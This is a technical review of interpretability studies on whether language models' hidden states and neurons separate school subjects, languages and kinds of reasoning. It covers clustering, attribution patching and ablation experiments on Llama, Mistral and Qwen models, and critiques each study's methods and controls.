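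Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, used a much larger sample and a method that doesn't rely on cosine similarity. They gave 9,181 multiple-choice questions from the 57 subjects of MMLU, with at most 200 per subject, to six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. At every layer they recorded the hidden state of the prompt's last token. They then searched for clusters in these hidden states without using the subject labels.

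The algorithm, density-peak clustering, treats a cluster as a region around a peak in the density of points. It begins by estimating the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the points vary. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of 2, although it sits in three-dimensional space. The estimate comes from distances between neighbours. In d dimensions, a ball's radius must grow by a factor of 2^(1/d) for the ball to hold twice as many points, so if a typical question's 32nd-nearest neighbour is 5% farther away than its 16th, d is about 14. Doimo and colleagues found roughly this value halfway through Llama-3-8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 entries.

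The next step is to estimate the density around each question:

density = k / (N × V)

Here k is 16, N is the number of questions, and V is the volume of the ball around a question that just reaches its 16th neighbour. The volume depends on the intrinsic dimension, so the algorithm needs the dimension first. In 14 dimensions, a question whose 16th neighbour is 10% closer than another's has about 4.4 times the density.

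A question is a peak if the density around it is higher than around any of its neighbours, and if it isn't itself a neighbour of a question with higher density. Every other question joins the cluster of its nearest neighbour with higher density. Some peaks are accidents of sampling, so the algorithm compares the density at each peak with the highest density on its border with another cluster. If the peak's density isn't significantly higher, the two clusters merge. The researcher sets how strict this test is, but not the number of clusters, and the clusters can have any shape.

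### Subjects near the input, answer letters near the output

Doimo and colleagues ran each model with up to five worked examples before the question. They also fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on MMLU questions. In the table, agreement is the adjusted Rand index between the clusters and either the subjects or the answer letters.

| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
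| Agreement with subjects, no examples | below 0.27 | below 0.27 | below 0.27 |
| Agreement with subjects, five examples | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Layer with near-pure clusters | 4 of 32 | 7 of 80 | 5 of 32 |
| Clusters with over 80% from one subject | 75 of 77 | 53 of 69 | 43 of 53 |
| Agreement with answer letters, five examples | below 0.05 | 0.35–0.40 | below 0.05 |
| Agreement with answer letters, fine-tuned | about 0.25 | about 0.45 | about 0.2 |

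The figures for subjects are maximums across layers, and those for letters come from the second half of the network. The paper's appendix gives lower maximum agreement with subjects for Llama-3-70B (0.65) and Mistral-7B (0.53), without explaining the difference. Both sets of figures are far above the scores without examples.

With five examples, the clusters in Llama-3-8B also formed larger groups: medicine with biology, philosophy with jurisprudence and moral disputes, mathematics with physics and chemistry, and machine learning with computer science. Without examples, clusters from the same broad field still tended to lie near each other, but some large clusters mixed many subjects.

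The clusters matched the subjects best near the input. With five examples, the match peaked at about layer 3 of Llama-3-8B and then fell. Without examples, it stayed low and roughly flat until layer 13. Around layer 16, the number of clusters in the runs with examples dropped abruptly from 60–70 to 10–20, and the remaining clusters no longer matched the subjects.

In the second half of the network, the last token's hidden state depends less on a question's subject than on its answer, because the model has to use that state to produce one of four letters. Between layers 20 and 30, the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B had four or five large clusters that together held more than 70% of the questions. In each of these clusters, over 90% of the questions had the same answer letter. Examples alone produced such clusters in Llama-3-70B but not in the two smaller models. Armstrong and colleagues saw the same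 grouping by letter in their pilot experiment.

The result for late layers may be specific to the last token. Doimo and colleagues didn't measure the hidden states of the question's words, which might still group by subject at layer 20 because the model doesn't have to output an answer letter at those positions.

### How far the examples create the clusters

The rise from below 0.27 to 0.82 may partly reflect prompts that became more alike, and not only a model that recognises the subject more clearly once it has examples. MMLU sets aside only five questions per subject as examples, and Doimo and colleagues drew theirs from this set. With five examples, every prompt in a subject therefore contained the same five questions, in varying order. If all questions were equally long, each prompt would share five-sixths of its text with every other prompt on that subject. A sample prompt in their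 slides also names the subject near the start, in the phrase "multiple choice questions (with answers) about abstract algebra".

The last token can draw on all the earlier text in the prompt through attention, so a model could produce nearly pure clusters by carrying forward the words that the prompts share, without recognising the subject of the final question. The early peak fits this explanation, because mixing in earlier words takes few layers.

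Shared examples are a weaker explanation for why related subjects group together, since physics and chemistry prompts have no examples in common. They do share vocabulary, though, which could be enough to group them in layer 4. A second set of about 6,700 questions also gave scores above 0.8 when the prompts included examples, so the result isn't limited to MMLU. But if those examples also came from each question's own subject, they could explain the high scores there too.

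A simple control would put the same five mixed examples, or five examples from a different subject, before each question, but Doimo and colleagues report neither version. If the questions still clustered by their own subject, the examples would be helping the model to recognise it. If they clustered by the subject of the examples, the shared text would be the cause.

For now, the scores without examples are the better guide to what a single question contributes, though they depend on the clustering algorithm's settings. For Llama-3-8B, the index was 0.28 when every local peak counted as a cluster, 0.15 at the default strictness and 0.02 at a stricter setting. With five examples, it stayed between 0.72 and 0.82 at all three settings. Without examples, last-token states therefore cluster only weakly by the question's subject.

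### Newer models and narrower topics

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, but more recent work covers parts of it. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) plotted hidden states for 14 high-school subjects from MMLU and found separate clusters at layers 2, 8 and 19. The plots used t-SNE, which arranges points on a page so that close neighbours stay close. t-SNE often draws clear gaps where the original space changes gradually, so the plots are weaker evidence than an index. They still suggest that some grouping by subject can persist well beyond the first few layers.

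Topic seems to matter less within a single subject. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) grouped the problems in a mathematics collection by the sparse autoencoder features they activated. The groups hardly matched the collection's topic labels (adjusted Rand index of 0.04). Some contained many problems on one topic, such as limits or group theory, but the groups also differed in solution length, problem format and difficulty.

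Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, argue that models organize math reasoning by solution method rather than topic. They had eight open models solve 3,800 problems, then fed each problem and the model's own solution back through the model. They recorded how active each component was over the solution and used gradients to estimate its importance. They clustered these profiles separately for each model and each source of problems, then asked two other language models whether the five most typical solutions in a cluster shared a specific method, such as checking every case in turn. The judges found a shared method in 77% to 82% of clusters, compared with 6% to 11% of control groups that mixed solutions from other clusters.

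Goudarzi and colleagues also asked for solutions to 50 problems using different methods. In seven of the eight models, changing the method moved solutions to different clusters, while rewording the problem mostly did not. This is the study's best evidence, because the problem and its topic stay the same. The judging is weaker evidence, because a cluster whose label merely repeated a topic counted as a failure. The profiles come from the text of the solution, which also changes with the method, so they may partly reflect wording rather than reasoning.

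The finding makes it more likely that the blocks in Pan and colleagues' matrix of exam subjects come from shared methods as well as shared topics.

Broad subjects may cluster better than narrow topics because they are easier to tell apart. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) reports that concepts people find more distinct are generally better separated in a model's activations.

### A single number for each layer

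Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, reduced hidden states much further. They sorted 30 MMLU subjects into mathematics, biomedicine, law and humanities, and recorded the last token's hidden state at each layer of Gemma-2B, Phi-3-mini, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. For each layer they pooled all the entries of all the hidden states in a domain and calculated one standard deviation:

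σ² = average of (entry − μ)²

where μ is the average of the same entries. Plotted from the first layer to the last, these values give one line per domain, which Hipolito Garcia and colleagues call a latent domain-related trajectory.

The lines for the four domains separated in all four models, and the standard deviations generally rose in deeper layers. Further training left the separation largely unchanged in the two models the team checked for this. DeBERTa, a model that reads text in both directions and doesn't generate it, showed no clear pattern. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues conclude that the hidden states capture basic characteristics of a domain rather than superficial features of the text. They also used hidden states to choose which model should answer a question, and this worked better than methods based on text similarity.

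A layer-wide standard deviation can't support that conclusion by itself. When the average entry of a hidden state is close to zero, as it often is, σ is roughly the vector's length divided by the square root of its number of entries, so it contains no information about direction. Shuffling the 4,096 entries of a hidden state would leave σ unchanged, although the next layer could no longer process the vector correctly. Two domains could therefore have the same σ at every layer while using entirely different directions, or differ in σ only because they use the same directions at different strengths.

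A few extreme entries can also determine the result. If a hidden state has 4,096 entries, half equal to 1 and half equal to −1, then σ is 1, and changing one entry to 64 raises σ to about 1.41. An entry this large might depend on punctuation or position rather than on the domain. In the Phi-3-mini results, the lines for mathematics and biomedicine ran close together, which is surprising if the lines reflect subject matter.

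To rule out an effect of prompt wording, Hipolito Garcia and colleagues added questions from four other collections. But each collection covers one domain and has its own format, from school word problems to passages from an encyclopedia of philosophy, so differences between domains could come from the collections rather than the topics. The team attributes the patterns to "the inherent characteristics of the datasets". The MMLU questions are a fairer comparison because they share a format, but they still differ in length and typical phrasing. The lines therefore show some difference between the domains, but it may not be one of topic.

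### Correlations within a text

In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied which units rise and fall together as a model reads, rather than how large their activations are. Their "neurons" are the entries of the hidden state, not the feed-forward neurons that most of the other studies examine. For each text, they calculated the correlation between every pair of entries across the tokens. The correlation is near 1 when two entries rise and fall together and near 0 when they vary independently. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 896 entries per hidden state, which gives 400,960 pairs for each text.

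A linear classifier using these correlations identified which of ten MMLU-Pro subjects a question belonged to. It outperformed one that used the activations themselves by 9.4% on average, and by as much as 28% for one subject. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the pattern of connections distinguishes the subjects. However, the comparison isn't equal, because the correlation classifier had hundreds of thousands of inputs per text and the activation classifier presumably had only hundreds. Correlations also use every token, whereas a single averaged or final vector discards how activity changes along the text.

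To compare subjects, the team averaged the correlations over all the questions in each subject and then correlated the averages with one another. Mathematics, physics and engineering correlated above 0.98 with one another and below 0.95 with law. The sciences formed one cluster and the social sciences another. Every pair of subjects correlated at 0.9 or above, so the subjects differ by small adjustments to a pattern they nearly all share.

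Some of the shared pattern comes from a few hubs, which are entries in the hidden state that correlate strongly with many others. In general web text, nearly 40 of the 50 strongest hubs in Qwen2.5-0.5B were hubs in every sample. When Zheng and colleagues set the strongest 1% of hubs to zero in a middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models, accuracy on MMLU fell by between 45% and 70%. Setting a random 1% to zero lowered it by less than 1%. Like the keystone neurons that Ji and colleagues found, these hubs matter for every subject rather than for a particular one.

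Zheng and colleagues' most specific claim is that entry 894 in layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B is a "STEM neuron". They fixed entries one at a time at values between −2 and 2 and counted how many answers changed. Fixing entry 894 changed 3.57 times as many answers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics as in social science. The main text overstates this result when it describes the entry as almost entirely dormant for social science, because at that ratio, fixing it would change 28 social science answers for every 100 STEM answers in equally large sets of questions.

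The result may also have a simpler explanation, since a very small model is probably unsure about many calculation questions, and almost any disturbance could change more of its STEM answers than its other answers. The ratio is notable only if it is well above the ratio for a typical entry. Because the team found the entry by searching through many, some of its lead over the others could be luck, and a fair test would use questions that weren't part of the search. Every earlier block can write to entry 894, so holding it at a fixed value overrides contributions from tens of thousands of feed-forward neurons. Even a perfectly selective entry wouldn't show that any of those neurons were reserved for science.

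### What decodability establishes

A linear classifier can identify a text's label from hidden states even when texts with that label cluster weakly. This can happen because clustering uses the distances between whole vectors, and most of each vector may have nothing to do with the labels. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) looks for clusters of texts that express the same emotion, but it also trains linear classifiers and warns that weak clustering doesn't mean the information is absent.

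Suppose hidden states within each subject vary in 100 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the means of two subjects differ by 4 in just one direction. The average squared distance between two texts is 200 if they share a subject and 216 if they don't. Because the squared distance between individual pairs has a standard deviation of about 28, each text has many close neighbours from the other subject, and a clustering algorithm would separate the subjects poorly. A classifier that uses only the direction in which they differ would misclassify about 2% of texts. A classifier could therefore identify subjects easily despite the low scores that Doimo and colleagues found without examples in the prompt and the dissolved clusters in later layers.

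If a classifier can tell groups of texts apart by their activations, the activations differ systematically between those groups. If it also succeeds on new texts from new sources, the difference probably doesn't come from one collection's format. Later layers could in principle use that information, because they also start by taking weighted sums of the hidden state.

Clustering by topic in hidden states doesn't establish that the model inferred the topic. A program that counts words can distinguish biology texts from law texts, and the token vectors that enter the first layer already carry the same information. A classifier trained on the average of those vectors would be a useful baseline, because only accuracy above that baseline would have to come from the model's own processing.

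Armstrong and colleagues found that high accuracy does not require selective neurons. To learn whether the information affects the model's answer, researchers have to trace or change what the neurons contribute.

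## Neurons that contribute to the answer

A neuron can be highly active on a question without helping the model choose the answer. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, silenced the neurons that were most active on school exam questions in Llama-2-7B. The probability of the correct answer fell by 45.4% on average, but silencing the same neurons on questions from unrelated subjects lowered it by 45.1%. These neurons matter about equally for every subject. Some active neurons may have no effect on the answer, for instance because other neurons cancel their output.

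To find the neurons that determine an answer, researchers often compare a minimal pair, which is two nearly identical prompts with different correct answers.

### How attribution patching works

Han and colleagues built minimal pairs for all 46 of their tasks. One pair consists of the sums 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, whose answers are 101 and 102. Activation patching is the direct way to test a neuron. A researcher runs the model on one sum, sets a single neuron to its activation on the other sum, and measures the change in the margin (the model's score for 101 minus its score for 102). Each neuron needs its own run, so one pair would take 1.77 million runs in Qwen2.5-32B.

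Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once:

attribution score = (activation on original prompt − activation on altered prompt) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the margin changes as the neuron's activation rises. A single calculation from the output back to the input gives the gradients for all neurons. The four neurons in this table are invented.

| Neuron | Activation on 86 + 15 | Activation on 86 + 16 | Gradient | Score |
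|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active on every sum | 8 | 8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Responds to 15, but later layers ignore it | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Responds to 15 and supports 101 | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Responds to 16 and supports 102 | 0 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The neuron that supports 102 has a positive score because both of its factors are negative. Like the neuron that supports 101, it helps the model tell the two sums apart. The neuron active on every sum scores zero, although its gradient is the largest and silencing it could do great damage.

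Comparing minimal pairs removes most of what this report's other methods would measure as topic. Both prompts are about addition, so a neuron that only detects arithmetic has the same activation on both, and the comparison excludes it. The remaining neurons carry the information that distinguishes one answer from the other.

The estimate assumes that the margin changes linearly with the neuron's activation. If a neuron's influence levels off as its activation rises, the gradient at the starting point exaggerates the effect. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for the connections between a model's components. They found a fairly weak match (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice as large as the measured effects.

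Feed-forward neurons seem to be an easier case for attribution patching. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) added a correction for curvature, which reduced the error by 72% to 90% for attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block). The correction reduced the error by only 2% to 7% for neurons measured after the activation function, where Han and colleagues measure theirs. Zhang and Wang attribute the small reduction to these neurons' nearly linear effect, which leaves little curvature to correct.

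The accuracy of attribution patching still depends on the task. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) replaced the largest estimates for Gemma-2-9B with exact measurements until the total error was 1% of the total effect. They had to measure only 32 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer for subject–verb agreement, but 5,664 for completing facts. Rankings of neurons may therefore be more reliable for grammar than for factual knowledge.

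### Four kinds of reasoning in six models

Han and colleagues grouped their tasks into four domains. The eight language tasks cover grammar, word forms and word categories. The 20 formal tasks cover arithmetic, logic, short computer programs and simple algorithms. The nine physical tasks involve questions such as whether an object floats or sinks, and the nine social tasks cover emotions, beliefs, goals, relationships and norms. The six models have between 24 and 123 billion parameters and come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families.

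For each task, the team kept the pairs that a model answered correctly in both versions. They added up each neuron's attribution scores over these pairs and selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest positive totals. This gave 1,311 to 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model.

The team then tested the selected neurons by ablation. They ran a model on one task, such as addition, and replaced the activations of neurons selected for another task, such as multiplication, with those from the altered sum. The table gives averages over the six models, with accuracy losses in percentage points.

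| Domain whose neurons were selected | Jaccard index, same domain | Jaccard index, other domains | Accuracy loss, same domain | Accuracy loss, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All task pairs | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

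Language is the clearest case, since the neurons for language tasks hardly affect reasoning tasks, and vice versa. The pattern holds in all six models, with no obvious trend by model size. In each model, the Jaccard index between two tasks from the same domain was at least 3.5 times that between tasks from different domains.

The result for social tasks is much weaker. Ablating social neurons hurt other social tasks more than non-social tasks, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.074). Ablating neurons from other domains lowered performance on social tasks by 3.7 points, almost half the drop from ablating social neurons, and that difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.146). Social tasks share more neurons with one another than with other tasks, but the ablation results don't establish a social module.

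The overall loss of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain task combinations. If each domain counted equally, the average loss would be 19.1 points.

The size of the losses also depends on what replaces the activations. Zeros or averages only remove evidence for the right answer, while values from the altered prompt supply evidence for the wrong one. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing formal neurons' activations with values from the altered prompt lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, compared with 8.0 points for averages and 6.2 for zeros. For social reasoning, the three losses were 5.6, 1.9 and 1.5 points. Tasks from other domains lost at most 0.7 points with averages or zeros, so the damage remained selective. But the model could evidently solve most problems without these neurons, even though giving them values from the altered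 prompt often changed the answer.

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) explain why the results of setting a neuron's activation to zero are hard to interpret. Activations are seldom exactly zero, so this can put later layers in a state that never occurs in normal use. A drop in accuracy may come from that unusual state rather than from the loss of the neuron's contribution. Replacing the activation with its value from an altered prompt instead uses a value that the neuron does take in normal use.

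Han and colleagues also give one example of how selective damage affects ordinary writing. They asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the 5% of neurons most important for language to zero, the model described the physics correctly but made grammatical errors and misspelled words. When they set the neurons for physical reasoning to zero, it wrote grammatical sentences but drew wrong conclusions.

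### How distinct the neuron sets are

The separation is strongest among the few neurons with the highest attribution scores. The overlaps in this table are averages over the six models. The accuracy losses are for Qwen2.5-32B alone and are averaged with equal weight for each domain, so the loss at 0.1% is smaller than in the previous table.

| Share of neurons selected | Jaccard index within domains | Jaccard index across domains | Ratio | Accuracy loss within domains | Accuracy loss across domains |
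|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 43.0 | 16.6 |

At the 0.1% cutoff, two tasks from the same domain share about 23% of their selected neurons, compared with about 6% for tasks from different domains. Most of the selected neurons are in the same layers, but even the 6% overlap is too high to come from chance, so particular neurons must be reused across tasks. The cutoff selects about 1,770 neurons per task in Qwen2.5-32B. Random selection would produce a 6% overlap only if every task's neurons came from the same pool of about 30,000, which is little more than one of the model's 64 layers.

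Some of the shared neurons may respond to how a question is worded. One physical task changes "Which one is easier to stack?" to "Which one is harder to stack?", and several logic tasks change "Which is right?" to "Which is wrong?". Both changes require the model to reverse its choice, and the same neurons could signal the reversal. Knowledge about bottles and bricks is equally relevant to both stacking questions, so neurons that supply it may cancel out.

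Shared formats could also raise the overlap within a domain. Seven of the nine physical tasks show the model two labelled scenarios and ask it to label a third, and three social tasks have a similar layout. The neurons that match a new scenario to the earlier labels could be the same whether the labels are "floats" and "sinks" or "moral" and "immoral". Comparing the physical and social tasks that have this layout with those that don't would show how much it contributes. (Han and colleagues also report that the similarity of the prompts' wording doesn't fully explain the overlaps, and that GPT-2, which fails the reasoning tasks, doesn't show the same separation between kinds of reasoning.)

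These domains are kinds of processing. Arithmetic and computer code, for example, belong to the same domain. The results therefore don't show that a model has separate neurons for biology and law, so they don't contradict Armstrong and colleagues' findings on school subjects.

### Circuits that are sufficient for a task

Hanna and colleagues asked a similar question in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, but set a stricter requirement for the parts they selected. For each task, they searched for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that can perform the task when everything outside it receives values from an altered prompt. A set of important neurons may not meet this requirement, because the model may also need many other neurons to produce the answer.

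They measured a circuit's success by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score on altered prompts) / (full model's score − score on altered prompts)

If the full model has a margin of 5 on the original prompts and −5 on the altered ones, a circuit with a margin of 3.5 has a faithfulness of 0.85. The team looked for the smallest circuit that reached this level. On average, these circuits contained about 0.7% to 3% of a model's connections.

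Five of the tasks tested formal language skills, such as subject–verb agreement and the plurals of invented words. The other five tested what the team calls functional skills, such as recalling capitals or tracking which object is in which box. The median Jaccard index was 15% between two formal tasks, 11% between two functional tasks, and 11% between a formal and a functional task, so by this measure there was no separate language network.

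Every circuit included all the feed-forward blocks, which accounted for much of the overlap. Removing the connections common to all circuits shrank each circuit by at least half but lowered the median overlap only from 11% to 10%. So particular pairs of tasks also share connections that are not common to every task.

A different comparison did separate formal from functional tasks. When Hanna and colleagues used one task's circuit to perform another task, the median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 to 0.05 across the two groups. Grouping tasks by these results put all five formal tasks together. Still, a typical circuit for one formal task recovered only about a tenth of the model's performance on another, too little to suggest a common module for language.

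Hanna and colleagues' results differ from Han and colleagues' partly because of method. A circuit must connect the input to the output, so it contains general-purpose components that a list of the top 0.1% of neurons can leave out. When Han and colleagues widened their selection to 5%, their ratio of within-domain to across-domain overlap fell to 1.4, the same as the ratio of Hanna and colleagues' 15% to 11%. The choice of tasks matters too. Five of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks depend on whether a word is singular or plural, compared with two of Hanna and colleagues' five formal tasks. Hanna and colleagues' functional group also combines abilities that Han and colleagues place in different domains.

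Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with what they call neurons. Again, the overlaps were low, while the faithfulness scores separated the groups. But their neurons are entries in the output vectors of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, so thousands of feed-forward neurons can contribute to each one.

### School subjects and languages

Chen and colleagues studied topic more directly, using six high-school subjects and six languages, mainly in Llama-2-7B. The subject questions came from MMLU, and the questions in different languages asked for facts such as a person's birthplace or employer. All were multiple-choice, so the team could study long answers while the model produced only a letter.

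The attribution method raises one of the two parts of a neuron's activation, the product with W_up, from zero to its actual value in 16 steps. At each step it measures the gradient of the correct answer's probability, and the neuron's score is the average gradient multiplied by the actual value. Sampling the whole path makes the estimate less sensitive to curvature. But because the method compares with zero instead of using minimal pairs, it doesn't cancel what all questions have in common, so neurons that help the model produce an option letter also score highly.

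The team therefore reduced the scores of neurons that appeared for many questions, multiplying each score by

log(number of questions / (number of questions for which the neuron appears + 1))

In a set of 1,000 questions, a neuron that appears for nine gets almost three times the weight of one that appears for 199. The team then removed "common neurons", which appeared for more than 30% of the questions. Many of these promoted option letters, punctuation or words such as "and". On average, between 11 and 17 neurons per question remained.

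The table shows how the probability of the correct answer changed when the team set the selected neurons to zero. "Same question" means the question for which the team selected the neurons.

| How the neurons were selected | Subjects: same question | Subjects: unrelated questions | Languages: same question | Languages: unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High activation | −45% | −45% | −31% | −29% |
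| An earlier attribution method | −86% | −85% | −87% | −48% |
| New method, common neurons kept | −59% | −34% | −71% | −8% |
| New method, common neurons removed | −28% | −5% | −56% | +2% |

For school subjects, the earlier attribution method was no more selective than choosing neurons by high activation. The neurons it found had large effects, but they affected unrelated questions just as much. Selectivity appeared only after the team filtered out shared neurons, and the effect on the original question then fell from 86% to 28%. For languages, even the earlier method found neurons that affected the original question much more than unrelated ones.

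These results don't show that the model has modules for whole subjects, because the team selected and tested the neurons on the same question. A neuron that helps the model recall one fact about cells would pass this test even if it didn't help with any other biology question. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by testing neurons on tasks other than those used to select them.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues did pool the neurons for each subject and used them to predict answers to new questions. For each option, they added up the gradients of its probability with respect to these neurons, then predicted the option with the highest total. The predictions were right for 96% of questions in biology, 67% in chemistry and 89% in geography, close to the model's own accuracy. But there were only about 20 questions per subject, and the wrong options came from other subjects, so a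 method could score well just by picking the option that matched the question's subject. Repeating the test with chemistry neurons on biology questions would show whether it matters which subject the neurons come from.

Chen and colleagues compared the pooled neurons and found more overlap between subjects than between languages. Related pairs, such as biology and geography or Chinese and Japanese, overlapped more than other pairs. They conclude that single neurons often store concepts from several subjects, while language neurons tend to serve one language. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that languages have far more selective neurons than school subjects, although the two teams chose their neurons in quite different ways.

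Removing common neurons could exaggerate the difference. If the team applied the 30% limit to each collection separately, the filter would exclude a neuron that appeared for every question in two of the six languages, since those make up a third of the questions, but keep one that appeared for half the questions in two subjects. Neurons that respond to a language may well appear for most questions in it, so the filter would tend to remove more of the sharing between languages than between subjects. Reporting the overlaps before and after filtering would show whether this happened.

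### Interference as an explanation

Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons keep computations from interfering with one another. To predict the next word of a detective novel, a model may need logic to narrow down the suspects, social reasoning to understand their motives and physical reasoning to follow the path of a bullet. If these all used the same neurons, their signals could mix. Learning could also suffer, because changing a neuron's weights to improve arithmetic might damage its contribution to grammar.

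A common alternative explanation in neuroscience is that specialisation saves energy, because the brain can leave most neurons inactive. Han and colleagues point out that training a language model doesn't penalise neuron activity, so separation can develop without any need to save energy. They argue that interference is the remaining pressure towards separation, but they don't test this.

Their own overlap figures fit poorly with the idea that interference keeps domains apart. If it did, different domains should share fewer neurons than random sets would, but they share far more. Interference might still separate some neurons while others remain shared because every task needs them. To detect this, researchers would first have to identify the neurons that every task needs and then check whether the rest overlap less than expected by chance.

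If mixed signals are the main problem, the computations that most often occur together should use the most separate neurons. Every reasoning task in the study also requires reading, and language neurons overlap least with the others, which fits this prediction. However, both Chen and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues find different languages more separate than school subjects, which doesn't fit, because languages such as Chinese and French rarely appear in the same passage and could share neurons with little risk of mixing signals.

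Interference during learning better explains why languages share few neurons, because training on Chinese can damage a neuron's role in French even if no text contains both. It could also explain why school subjects share so many, provided that what a model learns from an English biology text usually helps with an English law text too. Researchers could check this by computing the weight changes that texts from two domains would cause in the same neuron. The explanation would gain support if those changes conflict more for Chinese and French than for biology and law.

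However, separate neurons may develop without any pressure to prevent interference between signals. A neuron that detects plural subjects helps choose between "is" and "are" but doesn't help add 86 and 15, so nothing in training would push it toward a role in addition. Training two small models on the same material, arranged differently, could help distinguish between these explanations. Each text in the first model's training data would combine two kinds of reasoning, while the second model would see them only in separate texts. The first model should develop more distinct sets of neurons if interference drives the separation, but the two models should be about equally separated if usefulness alone explains it.

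## Silencing and amplifying neurons chosen by their activity

An attribution score includes an estimate of a neuron's effect on the answer, but a measure of activity doesn't. Researchers who choose neurons because they are active for a domain therefore have to change those neurons to test their effect. Most set the neurons to zero, and a few amplify them.

A drop in accuracy in one domain does not by itself show that the silenced neurons are specific to that domain. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025), silencing the 1% of neurons with the highest average activation lowered performance in medicine by 20%, and silencing 5% lowered it by 62.6%. The paper concludes that a small subset of neurons carries important medical information. But those neurons could just as well carry grammatical information, since Chen and colleagues found that the most active neurons can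 matter equally for every subject. To show that neurons are specific to a domain, an experiment also has to measure the drop in other domains and the drop from silencing the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

A 2023 experiment made both comparisons. A researcher removed neurons in steps from OPT and Galactica, two families of Meta models, starting with those that were active much more often on computer code than on general text, and measured after each step how well the model still predicted both kinds of text. On a rough scale from 0% (both abilities decline together) to 100% (one disappears before the other declines), the larger models scored about 65% to 75%. When the researcher tried to separate Python from code in general, the larger models scored only 20% to 35%, and the results for the smallest hardly differed from those of random removal.

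### Languages, code and school subjects

Armstrong and colleagues used a similar design for two kinds of domain, languages (with code) and groups of school subjects. For each domain, they took the 2% of neurons with the largest share of their activity in that domain and set them to zero on every token. They then measured the damage and subtracted the damage done by zeroing the same number of random neurons. The results for four neuron sets and four domains form a 4 × 4 table, called a damage matrix, whose diagonal holds the damage each set does to its own domain.

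For languages and code, the team measured the model's loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat, and each additional nat divides the typical p by about 2.7. Silencing a domain's own neurons raised its loss by an average of 1.82 nats in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.19 in Llama-3.2-3B and 3.37 in Mistral-7B, so the typical probability of the right token fell by factors of about 6, 9 and 29. The average changes in the other domains were −0.012, −0.060 and +0.006 nats. (A negative number means that the set did less harm than random neurons.)

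The most extreme case was Chinese in Mistral-7B, where the loss rose by 8.58 nats, compared with 0.013 on English. A model that assigned equal probability to all 32,768 tokens in Mistral's vocabulary would have a total loss of 10.4 nats. As few as 2,293 neurons, 0.5% of the model's total, were enough to raise the loss on Chinese by 6.09 nats. Armstrong and colleagues note that the damage on the diagonal grew with model size, but the three models come from different companies and were trained on different data, so size may not be the reason.

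It's less clear what the models lost. Most of the Spanish and Chinese neurons are in the last layers, where neurons mainly affect which token the model outputs next. Silencing the Chinese neurons may leave a model able to understand Chinese but not write it. Researchers could test this by asking questions in Chinese and requiring answers in English.

For school subjects, the team measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions instead. Silencing a subject group's own neurons lowered accuracy on that group by an average of 12.1 to 18.1 percentage points, depending on the model, and on the other groups by 3.1 to 7.6 points. Armstrong and colleagues call the matrices of these drops flat, which overstates the result, because accuracy clearly fell more on the group whose neurons were silenced. They also say that the drop on that group was never more than 2.4 times the drop on the others, but this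 doesn't fit their own figures. The model with the smallest average drop on the other groups, 3.1 points, had an average drop of at least 12.1 points on the silenced group, so its ratio was at least 3.9.

The higher average on the diagonal still doesn't establish that every subject group has some neurons of its own. Intervening on the elementary-science neurons damaged performance on all four groups. In the other three rows of the matrix, the team describes the damage on and off the diagonal as similar in size. Much of the high diagonal average may therefore come from one entry, the effect of the elementary-science neurons on elementary science.

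Accuracy also stops falling at about the level of guessing, while loss can keep rising. If a small model answers 35% of the quantitative questions correctly and would get 25% by guessing, its accuracy can drop only 10 points, whichever neurons the team silences. Some of the contrast between languages and subjects may therefore come from measuring them differently. The probability of the correct option would have been a fairer measure for the subjects.

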